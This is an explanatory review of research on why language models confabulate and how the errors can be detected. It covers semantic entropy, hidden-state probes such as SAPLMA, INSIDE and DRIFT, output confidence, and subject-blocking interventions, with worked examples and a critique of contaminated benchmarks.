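# Explaining why language models confabulate: hidden-state analysis, counterfactual prompts and gradient attributions

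## Confabulation and what would count as explaining it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write false statements, which usually read as fluently as true ones. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) asked Meta's model Llama 3 8B for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist. The model listed unexplained headaches, migraines and facial pain, often with numbness or weakness in the arms or legs, and supplied an abbreviation, NOFD.

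Researchers use the word hallucination broadly, for any output that is false or that a given source does not support, whatever the cause. Confabulation is a hallucination in which the model makes up content in place of knowledge it lacks or fails to retrieve. The alternative is abstention, where the model answers that it does not know. A reader can often catch a confabulation by looking the claim up, but it is harder to explain why the model produced it. Researchers have tried reading the numbers inside the model, comparing its behaviour on altered prompts, estimating which words and components contributed to the answer, and changing the computation while it runs. The recurring difficulty is distinguishing a cause of the fabrication from something that merely accompanies it.

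### One word, several meanings

*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) notes that the word "confabulation" comes from psychology, where a patient who confabulates produces false memories without trying to deceive. *Confabulation* (Sui and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons some writers prefer the term to "hallucination", including that it does not imply that a program has sensory experiences, but there is little agreement about the term beyond this.

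Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They exclude misconceptions that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. Ardoin and colleagues use the term for invented facts about entities the model does not know. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, use it for any fluent but incorrect content.

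Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, come close to reversing the 2024 definition, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. For them a confabulation is a confident error that survives every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". Three simple cases show how far apart the definitions are:

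| Case | Farquhar and colleagues | Ardoin and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different wrong birthday at each attempt | Confabulation | Confabulation, if the model does not know the person | Confabulation | Confabulation, if no variant brings out the date or an admission of doubt |
| KRAS G12D in one sample, G12C in another | Confabulation | Not one | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
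| The same popular misconception every time | Not one | Not one | Confabulation | Confabulation, on the same condition |

The measured rate of confabulation also depends on the test. Among questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B got wrong, Kim and colleagues classed 36 per cent of the errors as confabulations. When they added a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know", the share fell to 4 per cent, because most of these errors turned into admissions of uncertainty.

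If confabulation means making up content in place of missing or unretrieved knowledge, it includes the birthday example and, on most readings, the drug target example. It excludes the misconception, where the model has a wrong answer to retrieve.

### Four sources of false output

The invented disorder is a case of an unknown entity. There is nothing to retrieve, and the only correct response is to say so.

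A model can also misstate a fact that it otherwise gets right. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question six times, kept the questions it always answered correctly, and asked those again with an altered prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt included one worked example and an instruction to be entirely factual and precise. Three models, tested on two question sets, got 4 to 24 per cent of these questions wrong, with the highest rates when the prompt already contained false answers. A further instruction to be factual corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of these errors, depending on the model and the prompt, but at most about 3 per cent of the errors on questions that the model had never answered correctly. This gap is good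 evidence that failing to use knowledge and lacking it are different faults, since a reminder can help only with the first.

Models also learn misconceptions from their training text, and a model that repeats one may be using the same process it uses to state a fact.

The remaining source is departure from a supplied document, which *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* classifies under "faithfulness" rather than "factuality". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes a test that asks for a value the document does not contain, and the model fails if it makes one up. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is unfaithful, while an answer that follows a false document is faithful but wrong. For example, when Zhou and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B a passage stating that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election,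 the model adopted the name.

### Why training rewards a guess

None of this explains why a model that lacks an answer produces one anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical account in two parts.

The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Any such model can also be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, when half the statements to classify are valid and half are random errors, the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. No classifier can reliably judge facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays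 wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. The proof assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies, which pretraining encourages. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text poorly.

Later training is supposed to remove these errors, but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or an abstention. Under that rule a guess with any chance of success beats silence. Suppose instead that a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

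$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At $t=0.75$ a mistake costs three points, and guessing pays only above 75 per cent confidence.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same group tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On 4,326 short factual questions, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who picked models by accuracy would discard the more careful version. But the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that deducts one point for each error.

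This is a convincing reason to expect models to guess in general, but it does not identify what happened inside Llama 3 between the question about the disorder and the word "headaches". Many different mechanisms could produce the guessing that this incentive rewards.

### The parts of the machine

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word DEEPSEEK, for instance, can become the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. This is a likely reason why DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds the word contains.

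The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In Llama 3 8B there are 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state; it computes something from it and adds the result. The running total is the residual stream. In simplified form, for token $t$ and layer $l$,

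$$h_t^{(l+1)} = h_t^{(l)} + \text{attention}_t^{(l)} + \text{feed-forward}_t^{(l)}.$$

Attention mixes information from earlier positions into the current one, using weights it computes from the hidden states, so the vector at "Disorder" can carry information about "Neuro-Osseous Flux". The feed-forward part works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how closely the hidden state matches a pattern learned in training.

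After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into next-token probabilities. Each probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. When Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B who the US president was, without giving it a passage to read, the first token "Joe" scored 30.62 and "The" scored 25.87. The difference of 4.75 made "Joe" about 116 times as likely as "The", since $e^{4.75}\approx 116$. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so early tokens strongly influence the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that opens with "The early signs of" is likely to go on to invent some signs.

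A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. Training uses gradients to work out how to adjust each weight, a number in the network, to improve the predictions. Researchers can run the same calculation on a trained model to estimate how strongly the probability of "headaches" depends on each word of the question. This estimate is local, meaning that it describes the effect of small changes to the actual input, so it may mislead about what would happen if a word were absent.

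### Prediction, location and cause

Explaining a confabulation means finding out whether some signal predicts that an answer is false, where in the model that signal is, and whether changing the signal changes the answer.

Prediction does not require opening the model at all. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, works from repeated sampling. The researchers draw several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments, and use a second language model to group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers share a group if each logically implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simplest version, the share of samples in group $c$ serves as its probability $P(c)$, and the score is

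$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c).$$

Ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0, and ten that all differ in meaning score 2.30. A high score means the model is likely to confabulate on that question.

To compare detectors, researchers commonly report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the detector ranks a random false answer above a random correct one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Here are five made-up results:

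| Answer | Correct? | Ten samples, by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | Yes | All the same | 0 |
| A television service launched on 1 October 1998 | Yes | Five give the full date, five only the year | 0.69 |
| People use a tenth of their brains | No | Nine the same, one different | 0.33 |
| Signs of an invented disorder | No | Five meanings, two samples each | 1.61 |
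| Function of an obscure protein | No | All different | 2.30 |

Three false answers and two correct ones make six pairs. The false answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In the sixth, the brain misconception scores below the correct launch date. Both the misconception's low score and the launch date's high score are realistic. Farquhar and colleagues report a false alarm caused by a split between a date and a year, and in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement Farquhar acknowledged that the method does not catch consistent mistakes.

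Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for a classifier that used the model's final hidden state. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are now several generations old. An average AUROC also doesn't show which errors a detector misses. When Kim and colleagues allowed models to say "I don't know", seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations on average.

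Ardoin and colleagues chose layer 14 of Llama 3 because their prompts about known and unknown entities separated well there, and they found the clearest signal just before the first token of the answer. This shows where an outside classifier can read the distinction, but not whether later layers use it. A hidden state might encode that a name is rare. Since false answers are more common for rare names, a classifier could predict errors from rarity alone, even if the rest of the network made no use of that information.

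Only an intervention, which changes an internal value while the model runs, can test whether that value causes the answer. Ardoin and colleagues pushed the hidden states along a chosen direction, and Llama 3 then replied that the disorder did not exist. This shows that the altered value can influence the answer, but not that it produced the original fabrication, because a strong enough push may change an answer through a process the model does not normally use.

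Even a complete description of a model's computation also need not show that its answer is false, because that depends on the world. Qwen2.5-7B answered the question about the president with Joe Biden. That answer became false on 20 January 2025, though every weight, hidden state and probability behind it could have stayed the same. The model's internals may still contain some trace of whether it retrieved an answer or made one up. A detector built on that trace could work well on imaginary diseases but miss an outdated president or a thoroughly learned misconception.

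## Classifiers trained on hidden states

The most direct way to look for such a trace is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer is false. The probe does not change the model. It takes the recorded hidden states as input, much as a spam filter takes the words of an email.

### Building a probe

Training a classifier on hidden states requires a set of labeled answers. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 7B answer questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They used a second model, Mistral 7B, to judge whether the passage supported each answer. While Llama 2 generated each answer, they recorded its hidden states at all 32 layers for up to 96 tokens, which took about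 25 megabytes per answer. Most researchers keep far less, often just the vector at one layer for the answer's last token, because attention can carry information from the whole answer to that position.

The simplest probe is logistic regression:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is false. The label $y$ is 1 for a false answer and 0 for a correct one. Training starts from arbitrary weights. Each step sums $(p-y)h$ over the training answers and subtracts a multiple of that sum from $w$, then does the same for $b$ using $(p-y)$.

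Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that the training set held one false answer at $(2,1)$ and one correct answer at $(0,2)$. With $w$ and $b$ at zero, both answers get $p=0.5$. The false answer contributes $-0.5\times(2,1)=(-1,-0.5)$ and the correct one $0.5\times(0,2)=(0,1)$, which sum to $(-1,0.5)$. Subtracting this gives $w=(1,-0.5)$, while $b$ stays at zero because its two contributions cancel. The false answer now scores $\sigma(1.5)=0.82$ and the correct one $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. If training stops there, four new answers might come out like this:

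| New answer | Hidden state | $w\cdot h+b$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| False | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Correct | (2, 2) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Correct | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The probe ranks the false answer higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a cut-off at $p=0.5$, it classifies three of the four answers correctly. Raising $b$ to 3 would make the probe classify every answer as false, lowering the accuracy to 50 per cent but leaving the AUROC unchanged.

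Probes must be tested on new answers because hidden states have so many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 4,097 points, whatever their labels, so a perfect fit to a few hundred training answers doesn't show that a probe will work on others. On 5,000 held-out answers, Salehmohamed and colleagues reached AUROCs from 0.74, for a probe that averaged all the vectors, to 0.86, for one with its own attention layers. These scores measure agreement with Mistral's labels, including its mistakes. The labelling scheme also treats a proper refusal as correct, so part of a probe's score may come from recognising refusals, which anyone can see in the text.

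### SAPLMA, INSIDE and DRIFT

The best-known probe is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations). In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by swapping entries in a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They ran each statement through a language model and trained a small neural network, with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to classify it as true or false from the hidden state at the end of the statement.

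Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about a topic such as cities. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71 per cent for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same network reached only 54 per cent on vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which is some evidence that it was not relying on simple cues in the wording. To check for overfitting, they shuffled the labels at random. Accuracy on the training data fell from 86 to 63 per cent, so the network had been learning more than arbitrary labels.

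The results were weaker for statements that OPT had generated itself. On 245 of these, accuracy ranged from 56 to 64 per cent and AUROC from 0.66 to 0.76, depending on the layer. The probe classified about 70 per cent of the statements as true, and a stricter cut-off raised accuracy to between 65 and 71 per cent. This smaller test is more relevant to confabulation because it uses the model's own statements rather than falsehoods written by someone else.

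Researchers still use SAPLMA. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions and uses a separate development set to choose the layer. Choosing the layer by its performance on the test questions would inflate the score.

George Washington University's *Visualizing Confabulation Detection in Long LLM Responses by Watching Transition Vectors Change* looks for a model's own notion of truth without training a classifier. The researcher edited 20 AI-written responses to doctors' notes so that each recommended Benadryl, which was wrong for every patient, and tracked how close the model's internal vectors came to the word "True". Closeness seemed to fall between the preceding word and "Benadryl", but over a longer stretch of text the average showed no drop at that point. Comparing two neighbouring points can therefore suggest a signal that disappears in context. The test is small, and the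 model had not fabricated anything, since a person inserted the error.

INSIDE also needs no labels, but it requires several answers to the same question. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, draw $K=10$ answers and take the hidden state at the last token of each, from a middle layer. They then build a $K\times K$ matrix $\Sigma$ whose entries measure how closely each pair of vectors aligns, after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries. The score is

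$$E=\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma+\alpha I$ and $\alpha=0.001$ keeps the logarithm finite. Take two answers whose vectors have length 1. If the vectors are identical, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001 and the score is −3.1. If they are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0. A high score therefore means that the answers differ in content, as with semantic entropy, but without a second model to compare their meanings.

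INSIDE reached an AUROC of 0.80 with the original LLaMA-7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. Like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this overconfidence by clipping the most extreme 0.2 per cent of activation values at each end, which improved the detectors they tested by at most 1.8 points. *D-Score* (2026) measures the shape of the hidden-state trajectory in a single pass, without labels or repeated samples.

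DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) introduced in *PARALLAX*, looks at how hidden states change with depth. It takes four layers, at 60, 70, 80 and 85 per cent of the way through the model, and averages each over the tokens of the answer. For each of the six pairs of layers $a$ and $b$ it records

$$\phi_{ab}=\left[\,h^{(b)}-h^{(a)},\ \cos\!\left(h^{(a)},h^{(b)}\right),\ \lVert h^{(b)}-h^{(a)}\rVert\,\right].$$

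In Llama 3.3 70B, where a hidden state has 8,192 numbers, this gives the logistic probe $6\times 8194=49{,}164$ inputs. The differences between hidden states seem to add little, since a version that joined the hidden states end to end instead did slightly better on average across twelve models. This is expected for a linear probe, because any weighted sum of the differences is also a weighted sum of the hidden states.

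### When the test contains the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu published DRIFT in May 2026 as part of a much larger comparison covering 22 detection methods, 12 models and six test sets. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the other eleven models, which have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, with a handful of methods on two of the test sets.

Their main finding concerns the format of the tests. In four of the six, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the false one. To measure how much this gives away, they built a control that has no access to the model. It scores how far the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with the four contaminated test sets first:

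| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

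HaluEval consists of general questions for which ChatGPT wrote the false answers. DRIFT scores 0.96 on it, but a control that only compares the text of each answer with the reference answer scores 0.98, so DRIFT's score is no evidence that it detects anything inside the model. Detectors don't have the reference answer in normal use, but the prompts in this test included it, so the model's hidden states could reflect the same comparison. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the test with answers that the model generated freely, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

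The method that scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, a test set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, trains a probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten answers. It usually ranked false answers below true ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the model produces familiar myths with little variation, so reversing the score would give 0.73. A detector that treats variation as a warning sign can therefore do worse than chance on learned misconceptions.

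They conclude that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the only internal-state methods that consistently perform well, mainly because of their 0.91 on HaluBench. Both averaged 0.88 there across the twelve models. In the full results, another trained method, HaMI, scored 0.87 on HaluBench, and a probe that compares the hidden states just before and just after the answer scored 0.97, but neither did as well as SAPLMA and DRIFT on TruthfulQA.

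HaluBench is a less clean test than this conclusion assumes. According to *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), each entry already comes with a passage, a question, an answer and a pass or fail label, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers as freely generated. The labels apply only to the stored answers, so the twelve models were most likely given answers they had not written. *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) lists HaluEval among the six older datasets that make up HaluBench. This overlap may help explain why a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval still scored 0.73 on HaluBench, while probes trained on the medical and legal sets scored 0.33 and 0.35, worse than guessing. Text similarity scores 0.77 on HaluBench. SAPLMA and DRIFT score clearly higher, so they detect something beyond shared wording, but it may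 be whether an answer fits the passage rather than whether the model is making something up.

On RAGTruth, where experts labelled responses based on retrieved documents, even these two methods failed. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table shows two exceptions, the variance probe at 0.78 and a method called PRISM at 0.39. They do not discuss the 0.78, which would be by far the best result on the hardest test set, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The other scores look like chance. RAGTruth contributed 500 responses, and even if all of them counted towards the score, a useless detector would usually score between 0.45 and 0.55. One likely reason is that a long response can be accurate except for a single invented detail. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes that detail, and the last token may carry little trace of it.

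A month later, Aiersilan (2026) reported far better results in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. He tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to four bits per weight to fit on a cheap graphics card. Linear probes reached AUROCs from 0.90 to 1.00 on four test sets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA.

The same caution applies to these numbers because, as in the contaminated tests, the benchmark supplied every answer and the model only read it. Aiersilan showed the model one answer at a time, so no prompt contained both a true and a false answer. For HaluEval, however, he placed the dataset's background passage before the question, so the probe could succeed by detecting whether the answer agreed with the passage. The spread of attention in the first layer also separated true from false HaluEval answers, with an AUROC of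 up to 0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. Longer answers also give attention more tokens to spread over, so a difference in length could produce part of the effect. In either case, the model is unlikely to have checked a fact against its memory within a single layer.

Aiersilan's fourth dataset consists of simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. His four lists contain 78 facts, which yield 156 statements, one true and one false per fact. The dataset has 400 statements, so many must be repeats. He split it at random without keeping repeats together, so the probe was probably trained on many of the statements it was tested on, and its AUROC of 1.00 is unsurprising.

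The two studies can be compared directly on TruthfulQA because both ran Llama 3.1 8B on it in four-bit form. Aiersilan's linear probe scored 0.91, while SAPLMA scored 0.66 in the larger study. Choosing the best layer after the fact explains little of this gap, since Aiersilan estimates that using a fixed layer would lower the score by at most 0.02. The rest must come from details such as the prompt, the choice of wrong answers and the training procedure. The result supports the claim that hidden states differ between true and false text as a model reads it, even after four-bit compression, but it is much weaker evidence about answers that a model invents.

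His tests also clarify why INSIDE scores about 0.50 in both studies. It draws its samples from the question alone, so it gives the true and false answers to a question essentially the same score. Aiersilan points out that the test doesn't suit the method, and that sampling methods should do better when the model writes its own answers.

### Probes and output confidence

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, did use the models' own answers. They gave seven models 500 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer after minor normalisation, such as ignoring capitals. They then compared linear probes with a much simpler detector, the probability that the model gave to its own answer, adjusted for length:

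| Model | Parameters | Answers correct | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 10% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 44% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
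| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap in the results was 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, but the abstract gives it as 0.157. The comparison gave the probe an advantage, because Roy and colleagues report it at its best layer and token position. The probes had little training data, with 500 questions per model, though Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best scores on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled examples.

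This seems to contradict the larger study, where average token log-probability scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on all six test sets, but the two studies measured different things. Hussain and Kantarcioglu infer that models give false tokens high probability and that a detector therefore has to use internal states.

The first difference is whether the model wrote the answer itself. When a model answers a trivia question, a low probability means that other answers were nearly as likely, which is a sensible sign of guessing. When it scores an answer from a benchmark, the probability also depends on style, length and word choice. For example, Azaria and Mitchell report that OPT-6.7B assigned "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times as high as "H2O is water, which is essential for humans".

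Response length also affects how much an error changes the average log-probability. Suppose a model gives one invented token a probability of 0.05 where a known fact would have had 0.9, and all other tokens are unaffected. The log-probability of that token drops by 2.89. The average drops by 1.45 in a two-token answer, which is easy to notice, but by only 0.014 in a 200-token response. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an average difference of less than 0.01 between false and correct responses, so an error of this kind could easily go unnoticed in the average.

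The labels also differ between datasets. TriviaQA questions require a fact that the model either recalls or does not. RAGTruth labels mark whether a response is supported by its source documents, and a model may assign high probability to a true statement that the documents do not contain. In TruthfulQA, the false answers are often common beliefs, and a model can assign them as much probability as the true answers.

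An earlier result supports this explanation, because it comes from a single model that wrote all its own answers. Chen and colleagues found that an average of token log-probabilities, which they call perplexity, detected LLaMA-7B's errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than INSIDE. On CoQA its AUROC was only 0.64. They attribute its success on TriviaQA to the dataset's short answers, which are one or two words long. Answer length may not be the only reason, since TriviaQA questions also require recall, while CoQA supplies a passage.

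Averaging output probabilities can also discard useful information. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a classifier on the minimum, variance and trend of the token probabilities over each answer, and it scored 0.76 on HaluBench, where the plain average scored 0.56. Text similarity does just as well on that test set, so this is weak evidence of a real signal, but it is a reason not to assume that the plain average is the best way to use output probabilities. For short factual answers, a probe should at least outperform the model's own confidence. None of the results for long responses justifies relying on either a probe or the model's confidence.

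### Before the first answer token

Unlike a measure of confidence in a finished answer, a probe can run before the model answers. Ardoin and colleagues had found their clearest signal for unknown entities at this stage. Roy and colleagues tested for such an early signal on ordinary trivia by training probes on the hidden state at the end of the question, which they call position zero, and at the next four positions.

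At position zero, before the model has written anything, the hidden states give a modest warning of confabulation in most of the models. The AUROC was 0.66 in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, 0.63 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.60 in Pythia-6.9B. In the smallest Pythia model it was 0.48, no better than guessing. A system could use this warning to look up a document or decline to answer, but at these levels it would raise many false alarms.

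Roy and colleagues also argue that in larger models the signal is strongest at position zero, before the answer begins, and then fades. By position four it fell from 0.66 to 0.58 in Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.012) and from 0.63 to 0.60 in Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.038), but it did not change in Pythia-6.9B. Roy and colleagues state that the Pythia-1.4B result remains significant after the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings when researchers run several tests. With seven tests, however, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/7\approx0.007$, so neither result remains significant. The data support an early signal but don't show that it is strongest at position zero.

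Output-based methods could also detect false answers before generation starts. Roy and colleagues write that they cannot, which is true of methods that use the probability of a complete answer. But the pass that produces the hidden state at position zero also produces probabilities for the first answer token. A detector could use the spread of those probabilities without any training or another pass through the model. The study does not include this comparison, so it remains open whether the early hidden state contains a warning that the first-token probabilities lack. Adding the probe's direction back into the hidden state corrected none of the models' false answers.

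## What hidden-state signals represent

A probe that detects hallucinations well may be picking up falsehood itself or something that often accompanies it, such as an unfamiliar name. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, found early signs that familiarity plays a part. They trained a classifier on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B at the end of each prompt, before the model answered, and it predicted hallucinations with an average accuracy of 84 per cent across 15 kinds of task. The same method distinguished prompts about BBC news from 2020, which was probably in the model's training data, from prompts about 2024 news with 80 per cent accuracy. Hidden states therefore seem to reflect familiarity, although the classifier could also have relied on the different people and events mentioned in each year's headlines.

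### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject of a question, not whether its answer is true. The paper divides false answers into two kinds.

An unassociated hallucination owes little to the subject. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", and it might make much the same guess for any other unknown name. An associated hallucination comes from a strong but misleading link to the subject. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model might name Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. The same link gives the right answer to a question about where he taught law. (Cheang and colleagues' own example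 of a correct completion is that Obama studied in Chicago, which is also false.)

An associated error can look like correct recall because both can come from the same process. Earlier research on factual recall describes three steps in which early layers add information about the subject to the hidden states of its tokens, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into a prediction. No step checks whether the answer is true. If the model has linked Obama strongly to Chicago, these steps can produce "Chicago" as his birthplace in the same way they would produce "Honolulu".

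### Blocking the subject

Cheang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To classify the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original distribution $P$ to a new one $Q$. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

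$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}.$$

Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 0.9 and Portland 0.1, and blocking the subject swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is 0.37. If the probabilities only move from 0.5 each to 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.005. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as the threshold, and labelled wrong answers above it "associated" and the rest "unassociated". Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

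Blocking the subject could also matter because a father often shares his child's surname, which a model can copy without recalling anything. Such copying probably explains few of the labels, because only 1 per cent of answers about the least popular people were associated hallucinations.

The researchers then compared the three steps of recall across the groups by corrupting the hidden states of the subject and of the last prompt token, layer by layer, and by blocking the attention between them. The same parts of the network mattered for correct answers and associated errors, but the interventions affected unassociated errors much less. By layer 25 of Llama 3, the last-token hidden states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 both among correct answers and among associated errors, because each carried information about a different person. Among unassociated errors the average was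 about 0.5, which suggests that the shared wording of the prompts still dominated.

To test detectors, Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 false ones. They also tested three signals that need no hidden states. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
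| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The popularity score is computed from Wikipedia page views, without any information from inside the model, yet it does nearly as well as the best probe on unassociated errors. This supports the earlier suspicion that a probe can score well largely by detecting rare names. Popularity does not help with associated errors, which mostly concern well-known people. Associated errors made up 29 per cent of the errors about the most popular group of subjects, but only about 1 per cent of the errors about the least popular group.

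The scores in the right-hand column are high partly because of how the errors were labeled. Cheang and colleagues selected those errors because the subject had little influence, so any probe that measures the subject's influence should find them. They acknowledge this overlap for attention and treat the effects of corrupting the other hidden states as independent support. But the subject's hidden states can affect the answer only through attention, so this support is weaker than it looks.

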